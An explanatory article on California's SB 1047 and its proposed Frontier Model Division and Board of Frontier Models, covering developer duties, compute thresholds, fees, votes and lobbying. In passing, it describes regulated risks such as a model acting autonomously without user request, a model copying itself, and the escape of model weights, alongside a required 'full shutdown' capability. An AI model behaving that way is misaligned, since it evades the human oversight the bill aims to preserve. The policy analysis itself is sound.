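# California's Proposed Frontier Model Division and Board of Frontier Models

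## What was SB 1047, and which California state bodies were involved?

In 2024, California's legislature considered creating a Frontier Model Division, a state office to oversee the developers of the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models. The proposal was part of Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, by State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco. That summer, legislators amended the bill to put the Division under a new Board of Frontier Models, then removed the Division and kept the Board. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September. A narrower law, SB 53, followed in 2025 and relied on existing state bodies.

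Frontier models are among the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and laws usually identify them by the computing power used to train them. In its analysis *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the bill's target as models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". The advocacy groups Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice sponsored the bill, which in the California legislature means that they backed it from the start and worked with its author. The California Chamber of Commerce and several technology trade associations opposed it.

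### What developers would have had to do

The bill's duties for developers changed several times in seven months. The version that reached the governor, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), required developers to act before they began training a model. A developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, including by well-resourced attackers. It also had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training and every copy of the model under its control. This duty did not cover copies that other people had downloaded. The Assembly committee stressed this limit because open-source programmers feared a compulsory kill switch.

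The developer also had to write a safety and security protocol describing how it would test for dangerous capabilities, when it would shut a model down, and how it could change the protocol. Its requirements had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed them. The developer had to publish a redacted copy and give the Attorney General the full one on request.

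Before a model's release, the bill required its developer to assess whether the model could reasonably cause or materially enable a critical harm, keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. The bill prohibited release if an unreasonable risk remained. No state official had to approve a model. The developer judged the risk itself and was accountable for that judgement afterwards.

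The bill would have required each developer to hire an outside auditor every year from 1 January 2026. A senior executive would have had to sign an annual statement of compliance, and the company would have had to report any AI safety incident within 72 hours of learning of it. Safety incidents covered events that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numerical parameters that determine how it behaves) or a model acting in ways no user had asked for. Under the final text, developers would have sent the statements and incident reports to the Attorney General, rather than to the Division as in earlier versions.

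The Attorney General could enforce the bill by suing over any violation and asking for damages or a court order. Large civil penalties applied only where a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. A first violation could bring a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and later violations up to 30 percent. If that computing power cost $100 million, the maximum penalties would be $10 million for the first violation and $30 million for later ones.

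The courts would have asked whether the developer had taken "reasonable care". California law already applies a similar standard, making people liable for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. SB 1047 also listed evidence for a court to weigh, including the quality of the developer's safety protocol, whether the developer had followed it, and how it compared with the protocols of firms with similarly powerful models.

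Besides regulating developers, the bill required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough capacity to train a covered model, and to be able to cut off their access. It also allowed employees to take safety concerns to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner, the state official who hears wage and retaliation complaints, and barred their employers from punishing them for it.

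### Covered models and critical harm

SB 1047 applied only to a "covered model". Until 2027 a newly trained model had to meet two tests to count as one:

- its training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, a one followed by 26 zeros; and
- that computing power cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training began.

The smallest machine that the bill classed as a computing cluster could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second, so at full speed it would need about eleven and a half days to reach the threshold of 10^26 operations. A company that fine-tuned somebody else's covered model (trained it further on new data) itself counted as a developer only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million.

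The dollar test was added later. In *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), the Senate Judiciary Committee analysed a March version that covered any model above 10^26 operations and any model expected to perform about as well on common benchmarks. That could have brought in cheaper models as training methods improved. With the $100 million floor, by contrast, a model that passed 10^26 operations on cheaper hardware might have escaped the law. From 2027, state officials could have changed the number of operations by regulation, but only the legislature could have changed the dollar figure, apart from increases for inflation.

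The harms that the bill addressed were extreme. A "critical harm" was one of the following, caused or materially enabled by a covered model or a version derived from it:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that results in mass casualties;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where the model carries out the attack or gives precise instructions for it;
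- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model acting with limited human oversight, where the same conduct by a person would be a serious enough crime;
- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

The bill set no numerical threshold for "mass casualties". It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, so a developer would not have been liable for a model that repeated a published textbook.

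The Assembly committee called these requirements "the bare minimum" and said they largely matched what the leading companies already claimed to do. In a letter quoted in *SB 1047* (2024), a page by the nonprofit newsroom CalMatters, a coalition of industry associations objected that the federal government was already writing testing guidelines and that a separate California standard would confuse developers without making anyone much safer.

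### How California's executive is arranged

California's governor runs much of the state government through agencies, each led by a secretary who sits in the cabinet. Each agency sets direction and coordinates, while the departments within it, which have their own directors, do most of the daily work. A board, by contrast, consists of appointed members who decide by vote, and the law that creates it sets who appoints them and how long they serve. Under SB 1047, the governor, the Speaker of the Assembly and the Senate Rules Committee would have shared the appointments to the Board of Frontier Models.

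Voters elect the Attorney General separately from the governor. The governor cannot dismiss the Attorney General or order a lawsuit dropped, so a bill that moves a task from an agency to the Attorney General removes it from the governor's direct control.

Four existing bodies matter to the history of the Division. None of them had the job of supervising AI developers.

The Government Operations Agency (GovOps) oversees the departments that buy the state's goods, manage its buildings, run its civil service and collect its taxes. Its one earlier task related to AI came from a state law that required its secretary to plan how the state might establish where digital content came from and to evaluate the effects of deepfakes. GovOps was the second body proposed to house the Division and the only one proposed to house the Board.

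The Department of Technology (CDT) is part of GovOps. Its director is also the State Chief Information Officer. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, the director advises the governor on information technology, sets standards for other departments and tries to reduce duplicated systems. CDT also approves and oversees the state's technology projects. These duties all concern the government's own computers. The early versions of SB 1047 placed the Division in CDT, which would have given the department a part in regulating private companies.

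The Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) coordinates California's homeland security work and its response to wildfires, earthquakes and floods. It had no role under SB 1047, but SB 53 later gave it the job of receiving reports of serious AI incidents.

The Department of Justice (DOJ), led by the Attorney General, represents the state in court and brings consumer protection and antitrust cases. It also runs crime laboratories and keeps criminal records. DOJ knew how to investigate and sue companies, but testing an AI model or judging the quality of a safety protocol takes different skills.

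### From bill to law

A California bill must pass both the 40-seat Senate and the 80-seat Assembly. In each house, policy committees first examine its merits and often demand changes. SB 1047 passed the Senate's Judiciary and Governmental Organization committees, then the Assembly's Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee and its Judiciary Committee, according to *CA SB1047* (2024), a page on the legislative tracker LegiScan.

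A bill that would cost the state money must also pass an Appropriations Committee. Each house has one, and it mainly considers the expense. Bills above a set cost go onto the committee's "suspense file", where they wait until it decides on the whole batch at one hearing, without further testimony. Many never leave the file. SB 313, an earlier bill by Senator Bill Dodd to establish a state Office of Artificial Intelligence, stalled on the Senate's suspense file. SB 1047 spent ten days on the same file in May 2024 and came out with amendments.

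After the committees consider a bill, the full house holds a floor vote, and the process then starts again in the other house. If the second house changes the text, the first must agree to the changes. This mattered for SB 1047 because the Assembly rewrote it heavily. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists five amended versions between 5 June and 22 August. The version that 32 senators voted for in May was therefore rather different, with a Division inside CDT and no Board.

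The governor can then sign the bill, veto it, or let it become law without a signature. The 2024 deadline was 30 September, according to *Last-minute legislative decisions shape California's AI, privacy regimes* (2024), an article from IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 the day before the deadline. The legislature can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each house, which is 54 votes in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate. SB 1047 had passed the Senate with enough votes for an override but was six short in the Assembly, and the legislature did not override the veto.

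Signing SB 1047 into law would not have funded the bodies it created, because the bill contained no appropriation, which is the legislature's authorisation to spend and usually comes in the annual budget. A statute can create an office and set out its powers and staffing, but without an appropriation the office may have nobody to perform its duties. While the Division was still in the bill, it could charge developers fees, but the fees went into a special fund that it could spend only after the legislature appropriated the money. The final text also included CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster for research, in a section that would have taken effect only once a budget act funded it. The section on the Board had no such condition, so the Board would have existed in law whether or not a later budget paid for its staff.

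### Timeline and votes

The California Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024) records 48 votes for SB 1047 and 16 against in the Assembly's final vote on 28 August. Thirteen of the 77 members who had answered the roll that morning did not vote on the bill. Early press reports may give different totals because members can change their votes after the roll call, with the consent of the house, and the official record shows several such changes on other bills that day. Tech Policy Press (2024) and the European Audiovisual Observatory both give the Senate's final vote the next day as 30 to 9.

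California restarts its bill numbers with each two-year session, so the SB 53 of 2025 is unrelated to another SB 53 in the same Assembly journal.

| Date | Event | Vote (for–against) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February 2024 | Wiener introduces SB 1047 | – |
| 2 April 2024 | Senate Judiciary Committee approves it | 9–0 |
| 23 April 2024 | Senate Governmental Organization Committee approves it | 11–0 |
| 6 May 2024 | Senate Appropriations Committee places it on the suspense file | 7–0 |
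| 16 May 2024 | Senate Appropriations Committee releases it with amendments | 5–0 |
| 21 May 2024 | Senate passes it | 32–1 |
| 18 June 2024 | Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee approves it, with amendments that add the Board | 8–0 |
| 2 July 2024 | Assembly Judiciary Committee approves it | 9–1 |
| 15 August 2024 | Bill advances to the Assembly floor with amendments that delete the Division | – |
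| 28 August 2024 | Assembly passes it | 48–16 |
| 29 August 2024 | Senate agrees to the Assembly's changes | 30–9 |
| 9 September 2024 | Legislature sends it to the governor | – |
| 29 September 2024 | Newsom vetoes it | – |
| 29 September 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53 | – |

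## What would the Frontier Model Division have done?

In the versions of SB 1047 the Senate considered between February and May 2024, the Frontier Model Division was an office inside the Department of Technology (CDT). Developers would have sent it their safety protocols, certifications and incident reports. The Division would have published summaries of what it received, written guidance on safe development, and told the Attorney General about possible violations. The Senate Judiciary Committee described it as the "central governmental entity" that would oversee frontier AI in the state.

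The bill as introduced on 7 February did not name a head for the Division or specify its staff size. Its early workload was also hard to predict. The law firm Orrick (2024) noted in July that no publicly disclosed model had yet passed the compute threshold, so the Division might have opened with only a few companies to watch and no covered models.

### Why the sponsors wanted a specialised office

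In statements published by the Senate and Assembly committees, Senator Wiener and the bill's sponsors defended the duties on developers more than they defended the Frontier Model Division. Their case for the Division has to be pieced together from those statements.

Much of the division's role would have been to fill in details that the bill could not settle in advance. Wiener told the Senate Judiciary Committee that nobody could yet specify all the appropriate safety guidelines, or even which organisations would write them, because the field would keep changing. The division could have issued and revised guidance without a new bill each time.

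The need for expertise was another reason to create the Division. The Center for AI Safety quoted METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models. METR had warned that developers of systems more capable than GPT-4 and Claude now needed to check carefully whether a model could copy itself autonomously or cause catastrophic harm. To judge such checks, the state would need people who understood them. The committee agreed that oversight would take considerable technical sophistication and recommended building up the Division's resources.

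Wiener also doubted that the White House and Congress would act together, which left no federal regulator for the state to rely on.

Some supporters thought the proposed office was too weak. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, wrote that "Big Tech companies should not be grading their own homework". It wanted the state either to let the Division audit developers or to require audits by independent firms that the Division had certified. The Senate's versions of the bill did neither, although the Assembly later added compulsory audits.

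### The Division's tasks

The bill as introduced gave the Division twelve numbered tasks. One was to review developers' annual certifications and publish summarised findings. The bill did not specify what a review involved or what should happen if the Division thought a certification was wrong. The Division was also to advise the Attorney General on potential violations, which was the only way a bad filing could lead to a penalty.

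The Division also had to issue "guidance, standards, and best practices", including more specific requirements under the developers' duties. The word "guidance" usually suggests advice, but here it carried legal force in three places:

- Unless its model was exempt, a developer had to implement all "covered guidance". This meant the Division's guidance, together with industry best practices and guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that develops technical standards.
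- The developer's safety protocol had to meet any further criteria that the Division set in guidance.
- If the Division had identified a risk before a model's release, the developer could not reasonably ignore that risk when it claimed that the model was safe.

These provisions would have given the Division some influence even though it had no enforcement powers. Amendments at the end of April gave it until 1 July 2026 to publish guidance on how to tell whether a model was covered and whether it qualified for an exemption. The bill also required it to review its guidance at least every 24 months. Under this version, the Division could explain the compute threshold but not change it. The Assembly's later amendments would have given it that power.

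The bill would also have required the Division to set up a scheme for accrediting outside auditors, who could certify that a developer followed its standards. Accreditation would have lasted three years and could be extended. The April text described the scheme as "optional". Developers were to conduct audits, "including through third parties as appropriate", so they could decide whether to hire an accredited firm.

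The Division would have had to publish anonymised versions of the safety incident reports it received from developers. Keeping them anonymous might have been difficult, because so few companies were above the threshold that readers could often have guessed whose incident it was.

The Division would also have had tasks less closely tied to the daily supervision of developers. It would have issued guidance on which AI events were likely to amount to a state of emergency and what the governor could order in response, though this guidance would not have limited the governor's authority. It would also have appointed a committee to advise the governor on when to proclaim a state of emergency. A second committee would have written testing guidelines for developers of less dangerous open-source models and considered incentives for those developers, including tax credits. The Division also had to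 draft model jury instructions for the Judicial Council, which makes policy for California's courts. The instructions would have helped jurors compare a developer's safety protocol with those of its competitors and decide whether following the protocol might have prevented the harm.

The bill the Senate passed on 21 May no longer included three of the division's original tasks: hosting confidential meetings where developers could share safety practices, advising the legislature on AI bills, and monitoring AI risks and markets.

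In a letter of 26 March on behalf of several trade associations, the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber, 2024) objected to a new regulator with "an ambiguous and ambitious purview" whose tests and benchmarks could conflict with federal rules. CalChamber highlighted the Division as one of four concerns when it summarised the letter for its members in April. The complaint about breadth was fair, since few offices both write technical standards and draft jury instructions. The worry about federal conflict was weaker, because the bill also directed developers to follow NIST's guidance, though it did not explain which guidance would prevail if NIST and the Division disagreed.

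### One developer's year

Suppose that the version the Senate passed in May has become law, the legislature has funded the Division, and a fictional company called Tamarack plans to train a model with more than 10^26 operations.

In January, Tamarack considers whether to claim a "limited duty exemption". The bill offered this exemption to a developer that could reasonably rule out that its model had a "hazardous capability" or might come close to having one. A hazardous capability was the ability to help someone cause a critical harm that would be significantly harder to cause without such a model. The developer had to allow a margin for safety and consider how others might modify the model later.

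Tamarack cannot test its model because the model does not exist yet, but the bill let a developer rely on a comparison. The planned model would qualify for an exemption if it would perform worse than another model on all the relevant benchmarks and have no greater general capability. That other model had to be either already exempt, or smaller and plainly lacking hazardous capabilities. Tamarack expects its model to beat every competitor, so it cannot claim the exemption. To claim it, a company would send the Division a certification, under penalty of perjury, explaining why its model qualified. It would then avoid most of the duties that follow.

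Tamarack therefore has to secure its systems, make sure it can shut the model down, and write a safety and security protocol. It sends the Division a copy and starts training the next day, because the bill does not require it to wait for a reply. In March it changes its testing plan and has ten business days to send the Division the new version.

Training ends in June, and Tamarack tests the finished model. Good results would give it another chance to claim the exemption, this time by filing a sworn certification of its test methods and results. The certification would be due "within 90 days", apparently of the finding, and no more than 30 days after release. But Tamarack's tests suggest the model could help someone make a biological weapon, so the company cannot claim the exemption. It may still release the model in August if it adds reasonable safeguards and concludes that no unreasonable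 risk remains.

At 9 a.m. on a Monday, Tamarack discovers that an intruder has copied the model's weights. It must report the theft to the Division by 9 a.m. that Thursday.

The annual certification is due in December, on a date and in a format the Division has chosen. The chief technology officer, or someone more senior, must sign it under penalty of perjury. The certification describes the hazardous capabilities the model has or may have, the test results, and the risk that Tamarack's protocol will not be enough to prevent harm. The Division can also ask for other useful information and charge a filing fee.

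In the bill as introduced, the threat of perjury applied only to a claim of safety made before training. The Senate Judiciary Committee suggested that Wiener make the rules for later certifications consistent with those for that claim, and the April text extended the penalty to them. In its March letter, CalChamber objected that the certainty developers needed was "impracticable if not impossible to obtain". Chamber of Progress, another trade group, called the certification requirements "unaccountably broad and hopelessly unworkable" in *CA SB 1047 AI Safety Bill OPPOSE* (2024).

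The risk was smaller than these objections suggest. Perjury means knowingly swearing to something false, so an executive who made an honest mistake would not have committed it. The bill would also have protected a developer that claimed an exemption in good faith before training and turned out to be wrong. The developer would have had to report the error to the Division within 30 days of finishing training and stop operating the model until it met the other requirements. Even so, the officer who signed would have personally faced any criminal charge, which is a stronger reason to be careful than a fine on the company.

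The trade associations were also uneasy about sending sensitive documents to the state. In a letter of 8 May, *SB 1047 Sen. Approps. Coalition Oppose* (2024), the Software and Information Industry Association (SIIA) and the other signatories argued that developers should keep the records themselves. They had some reason for concern, because a safety protocol might describe a model's weaknesses in detail, and the bill as introduced had no rules on how the Division should store or protect the filings.

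### Where the Attorney General took over

Suppose the Division notices from Tamarack's certification that the company skipped tests its own protocol required. In response, the Division can only raise the matter with Tamarack, reflect it in the published summary and advise the Attorney General. It cannot search Tamarack's offices or demand its internal emails, although it can ask operators of computing clusters for the customer records that the bill made them keep for seven years.

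The bill as introduced said the Attorney General "shall" sue on reasonable cause to believe someone was violating the law. In April, Wiener changed this to "may", so the Attorney General could choose not to act on the Division's advice.

If the Attorney General sued, a court could award damages, order a full shutdown, or impose a civil penalty. The maximum penalty for a first violation was 10 percent of the total cost of developing the model, excluding labour. The final bill also set the maximum at 10 percent, but of a narrower set of costs. If Tamarack had spent $120 million on computing power and $30 million on data and other non-labour costs, its first penalty could have reached $15 million. The June text, the last to place the Division in CDT, based the penalty on computing power alone, so Tamarack's maximum would have been $12 million. It also ruled out civil penalties for violations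 before 2026.

A court could order a model deleted only in response to harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The early versions put no such condition on the civil penalty, so Tamarack could have owed millions of dollars for the skipped tests even if nobody had been hurt.

### What counted as an AI safety incident

The bill as introduced listed four kinds of event, any of which a developer would have had to report:

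- a covered model acting on its own in "a sustained sequence of unsafe behavior" that no user had asked for;
- the theft, misappropriation, malicious use, accidental release or escape of a covered model's weights, or unauthorised access to them;
- a critical failure of the technical or administrative controls that limited access to a hazardous capability, including controls on modifying the model;
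- unauthorised use of a covered model's hazardous capability.

A developer would have had 72 hours to report an incident, starting when it learned of the incident or learned enough to reasonably believe that one had happened. It could not have waited to finish investigating before reporting.

This first definition was so broad that an employee who opened a file of model weights without permission would have caused a reportable incident, even if the weights never left the building. The definition was also vague in places. CalChamber pointed out in its March letter that the bill did not define "unsafe". The trade associations added that developers of open-source models would have to monitor everything other people did with their models.

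Later versions dealt with much of this. By May the bill had dropped the word "unsafe", and a model's unrequested behaviour counted only if it materially increased the risk of someone using a hazardous capability. Thefts and failures of controls no longer counted if the model was exempt. The June text limited reporting on derivative models to those in the developer's custody, control or possession. Because the bill treated even an unmodified copy as a derivative, the original developer no longer had to report on copies that other people had downloaded.

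The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection then narrowed the whole list. From June, an event was an AI safety incident only if it "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm", and unauthorised use counted only if it was use "to cause or enable a critical harm". The employee who opened the file would no longer have triggered a report unless the access made a catastrophe more likely. The narrower definition would have spared the Division many trivial reports, but it also left developers to judge whether an event was serious enough to report, and a company could have used that discretion to conceal one that was.

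### Fees and the Programs Fund

The Division was meant to fund itself through fees on developers, including one for each certification. The fees could cover the reasonable costs of its work but not exceed them. The bill set no amounts. The fewer developers there were above the threshold, the more each might have paid, and a single developer could have faced the whole cost.

SB 1047 would have put the fees into a new account within the state's General Fund, called the Frontier Model Division Programs Fund. Collecting the fees would not have allowed the Division to spend them, because California's constitution allows money to leave the treasury only through an appropriation made by law. A bill can include a standing appropriation that lets an office spend its fees each year without further permission, but SB 1047 did not include one.

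Fee funding would therefore not have made the Division financially independent. Legislators could have released less than the Division collected and left the rest in the account. The Division would also have needed experts to write guidance and design forms before developers could file anything, but most of its fees would have arrived with the filings. State taxpayers would most likely have had to pay for its first months. The trade associations' case in May included a warning that the Division and CalCompute would cost tens of millions of dollars in a difficult budget year.

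### Was it a licensing authority?

A licence is official permission to do something that would otherwise be unlawful. A company cannot sell a new drug in the United States, for example, until the Food and Drug Administration approves it. Some opponents of SB 1047 argued that the bill would have a similar effect on AI, because developers could not train a model until they had certified that it was safe.

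The early texts divided the main decisions as follows:

| Decision | Who would have made it |
|---|---|
| Whether a model was safe enough to train or release | The developer |
| Whether to approve a model in advance | Nobody |
| Which outside auditors to accredit | The Division |
| Whether to sue a developer | The Attorney General |
| Whether to impose a civil penalty or order a shutdown | A court |

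The Division would have had no power to issue licences, fine developers or order them to shut down a model. A developer that filed a poor safety protocol could still have begun training, although it would have risked a lawsuit.

The trade associations' argument depended on the "positive safety determination", the first versions' term for the claim of safety that developers could make before training. In March, CalChamber wrote that a developer could not start training a model until it had made the determination, but had to train and test the model to know whether it was safe. CalChamber argued that the bill therefore put developers in "a perpetual catch-22" and prevented them from training frontier models altogether.

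The Senate Judiciary Committee replied that this misread the bill, and the bill's wording supports the committee. A developer had to determine *whether* it could make a positive safety determination. If it could not, it could still train the model after putting the required protections in place. The committee expected most developers to be unable to make a positive determination.

In April, Wiener changed the wording to make the point clearer. A developer "may" now decide whether its model qualified, and the determination became the limited duty exemption. In their May letter, SIIA and the other trade associations called the change "a distinction without a difference", because the test for the exemption was almost the same and developers without one still had to meet the same requirements. That was largely true, but there was still no catch-22. The bill gave developers without an exemption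 safety duties to meet while they trained their models, so it allowed them to train.

The critics could have made a stronger argument about the Division's guidance. Developers without an exemption would have had to implement it, and the bill set out no procedure for writing it. Strict guidance could have made training much slower and more expensive without the Division ever refusing permission. It could also have required particular tests before release. This would not have been licensing, since a developer that disagreed could have gone ahead and defended its decision in court. But a cautious company might have asked for the Division's opinion first and treated it as binding.

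In June the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also rejected the charge, writing that the bill "does not create a state-sponsored licensing regime for AI". It was more sympathetic than the Senate committee to the catch-22 argument, which the Chamber had by then rewritten to fit the new exemption. The committee found it confusing to ask developers to assess a model "before it exists". It also thought a bill based on the dangers of very large models should not exempt some of them. Its amendments removed the exemption, so the developer of every covered model would have had to write a protocol, assess the risks and report to the Division each year. They also weakened the Division's guidance, which developers would now only have had to "consider".

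## Why was a Board added and the Division then removed?

In June 2024 an Assembly committee gave the Frontier Model Division the power to change which models SB 1047 covered, and added the Board of Frontier Models to supervise the Division. Two months later Senator Wiener took the Division out of the bill after complaints that it would create too much bureaucracy. The amended bill gave the power to write rules to the Government Operations Agency (GovOps) and sent developers' reports to the Attorney General instead. It kept the Board, added members, and gave it the right to block GovOps's rules.

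### The Division's new powers

*SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 18 June, set out the amendments that created the Board. The amendments also gave the Division the jobs of updating the compute threshold each year from 2027 and accrediting the outside auditors that every developer would need from 2028.

The committee wanted an adjustable threshold because nobody knew how dangerous a model of a given size would be. The most advanced models of the time had used about 10^25 operations, the level at which the European Union had already set a comparable threshold. The committee thought a model of that size was unlikely to cause a critical harm, but better data and designs might one day make it capable of one. A threshold of 10^26 could also prove too low. If models of that size turned out to be harmless, the Division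 would waste its time on them while developers trained models up to a thousand times larger.

The threshold for fine-tuning had a more serious problem. A company that fine-tuned another developer's covered model became responsible for it only after using 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of what the smallest covered model needed. Far less training can change how a model behaves. The committee cited leaked figures suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens (the fragments of text that language models process). According to OpenAI's guidance, a model's behaviour begins to change after 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, about one 65-millionth of that amount. The original developer would therefore have remained responsible for a model that others could alter substantially, and the committee doubted that any developer could take on that responsibility.

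Accreditation was less new, because the bill already required the Division to run an optional scheme. The committee made it compulsory for developers to use an accredited auditor. From 1 January 2028, a developer would have needed a certificate of compliance from such an auditor before using or releasing a covered model.

The certificate was the closest SB 1047 came to a licence. A private firm would have issued it, but the Division would have decided which firms could do so. This made the committee's assurance that the bill created no licensing regime harder to defend after its own amendments than before them. On 3 July the California Legislature replaced the certificate with an annual audit that would not have delayed a release, and replaced the accreditation of firms with non-binding guidance on how to conduct audits. Within about two weeks of the Board being added to the bill, the Division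 had therefore lost almost all of one of the two powers the Board was meant to supervise.

### How far could the Division have moved the threshold?

A new threshold had to reflect technological developments, scientific literature and widely accepted national and international standards. It also had to apply to the models that posed "the greatest risk" of causing or enabling critical harms. Under the 3 July text, the Division had to consider three further things:

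- how much computing power had gone into covered models already identified as reasonably likely to cause or enable a critical harm;
- similar thresholds in federal law, guidance or regulations;
- the views of academics, industry, government bodies and the open-source community.

If a developer had challenged a new threshold, a court could have checked it against these criteria, but they would not have determined what the number should be. Some model always poses the greatest risk, so that standard does not determine whether a law should cover two models or twenty. The final bill instead referred to models that posed "significant risk", which was still vague but allowed for the possibility that no model, or a great many, needed regulating.

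The Division would have had to issue its first update by 1 January 2027. If it missed that date, the original figures would have stayed in force until it adopted a regulation. If the Division had been slow or unfunded, California would still have had a threshold, though possibly an outdated one.

The firmest limit was the $100 million floor. A new model had to meet both the operations threshold and the cost threshold, and the Division could change only the number of operations. CalMatters' transcript of the hearing, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024), records Wiener stressing that the floor would stay and rise with inflation.

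Suppose that Tamarack, the fictional company from the example above, plans to train a model with just over 10^26 operations. Cloud computing costs $1.20 per 10^18 operations, so training costs $120 million and the bill covers the model. If the price falls to 90 cents before Tamarack trains its next model, the same number of operations costs $90 million, and the new model is exempt even if it is more dangerous than the old one.

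The Division notices and halves the threshold to 5 × 10^25 operations. This doesn't affect Tamarack, whose model already exceeded the operations threshold and fell short only on cost. At 90 cents, a model needs more than about 1.1 × 10^26 operations to cost over $100 million, so any operations threshold below that has no effect.

| Price of 10^18 operations | Cost of 10^26 operations | Operations that $100 million buys |
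|---|---|---|
| $1.20 | $120 million | 8.3 × 10^25 |
| $0.90 | $90 million | 1.1 × 10^26 |
| $0.60 | $60 million | 1.7 × 10^26 |

The Division could still have made the law narrower. At 60 cents per 10^18 operations, a threshold of 3 × 10^26 operations would have exempted every model that cost between $100 million and $180 million. As computing became cheaper, the Division would have kept its power to exempt models but lost most of its power to add them. Inflation of 3 percent would have slightly weakened the power to add models by raising the $100 million cost floor to $103 million.

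The committee recognized this problem, writing that the legislature might have to change the floor if 10^26 operations came to cost less than $100 million and models of that size proved broadly capable of causing critical harms. But the new power was meant to avoid waiting for another bill, and a model's cost is a poor guide to its danger. The argument for leaving the decision to legislators was that, with the floor in place, small companies could be sure no official would later decide to regulate a cheap model.

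The assurance also had a gap, because the June and July texts set no minimum cost for fine-tuned models. The Division could have lowered the fine-tuning threshold to a level that a small company might reach, and the committee's figures on how little training it takes to change a model gave it a reason to do so. Wiener told the hearing that the bill was "not about regulating startups", which was true for companies training new models but less certain for those adapting existing ones. The August amendments closed the gap by setting a $10 million minimum for fine-tuning.

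At the same hearing, Ronak Daylami of the California Chamber of Commerce objected that the Division now had "expanded authority to change the threshold". For new models, uncertainty about the threshold would have affected only companies that could spend more than $100 million on computing power, but companies that fine-tuned models had more reason for concern until August.

### A Board to supervise the Division

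The committee added the Board because the Division would now decide which companies the bill covered and "how strictly to enforce compliance". The committee wanted this work to have proper "transparency, accountability, and public participation". A board suited that purpose because California's open-meetings law generally requires state boards to announce their meetings and hold them in public, while the head of an ordinary office can make decisions in private.

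The Board would have had five members from 1 January 2026. The governor would have appointed one from the open-source community, one from the AI industry and one from academia, each subject to Senate confirmation. The Speaker of the Assembly and the Senate Rules Committee would have appointed one member each, with no required background. The committee hoped this mix of perspectives would keep the Division's work "fair and free of bias".

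These seats alone would probably not have achieved that. Three of the five were for people with a particular connection to AI, and neither the June amendments nor the 3 July text barred the industry member from working for a company the Division oversaw. No seat was reserved for an expert in weapons or cybersecurity, although the bill was about those harms. The governor would have chosen a majority of the members and could also have appointed the Board's executive officer, who would have run its administration and served for as long as the governor wished.

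The Board's powers were even less clear. The 3 July text put the Division under the Board's "direct supervision" without specifying what that involved. It did not require the Board to vote on a new threshold, for example, or set out what would happen if the Board and the Division disagreed. The committee knew the design was unfinished, and Wiener had agreed to keep working on the Board's structure and responsibilities.

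The amendments also moved the Division from the Department of Technology (CDT) to GovOps, CDT's parent agency. The committee gave no reason for the move. One likely advantage was that the Board could supervise the Division without going through the director of CDT. CDT's experience was also mostly with the state's own computers, and it would still have managed CalCompute under the June and July texts.

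Wiener accepted the amendments at the start of the hearing. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Assembly Committee Rollcalls* (2024), three Republicans, including the vice-chair, Joe Patterson, did not vote on the bill. No committee member voted against it.

### What Anthropic asked for

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, expected the bill to apply to companies like itself. On 23 July it wrote to Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, opposing the bill as it stood but promising to support it if legislators made all its proposed amendments. One of these was to "eliminate the Frontier Model Division" (Anthropic, 2024).

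Anthropic's objection to the Division followed from a broader objection to what it called "pre-harm enforcement". Under the July text, the state could sue a developer for large penalties over an inadequate safety protocol, even if nobody had been hurt. Someone therefore had to define what counted as adequate, and the Division would have written the guidance. Anthropic wanted the state to require a protocol but leave its contents to the company, which would share liability if a poor protocol contributed to a catastrophe. The state would then not need an office to write standards in advance.

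Anthropic's safety policy, the first of its kind in the industry, was less than a year old. Senior staff, including the chief executive, had spent months drafting it, but the first product launch under it still exposed many ambiguities. Anthropic argued from this experience that a state office was likely to make worse mistakes, because the office's staff would not have developed frontier models themselves. The company called the Division's mandate "broad yet vague" and warned that the Division's opinions or political agenda might lead it to harm startups and independent developers as well as the largest companies.

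The argument about uncertainty was strong. In 2024, nobody could point to a settled set of tests for frontier model safety, and a bad test can be hard to remove once the law depends on it. The argument was weaker against the bill after the June amendments, which reduced the duty to follow the Division's guidance to a duty to consider it. The complaint about inexperience was an argument for hiring people from AI companies, and it also applied to any other state agency that took over the work.

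Liability after the event gives a developer less reason to prevent a catastrophe if the damage could exceed what its assets and insurance would cover, and the bill dealt with mass casualties. Anthropic's proposal would still have let the state sue before a catastrophe if a company failed to publish or follow its protocol, lied about it, or created an imminent risk of catastrophe.

Anthropic proposed to keep the Division's power to adjust the compute threshold, but only in one direction. GovOps could raise the threshold after publishing a proposal and inviting comments, but could not lower it. The aim was to exempt more models as people learned which were harmless. The Division could have moved the threshold either way, but in practice the $100 million floor would have pushed it to raise the threshold as computing became cheaper.

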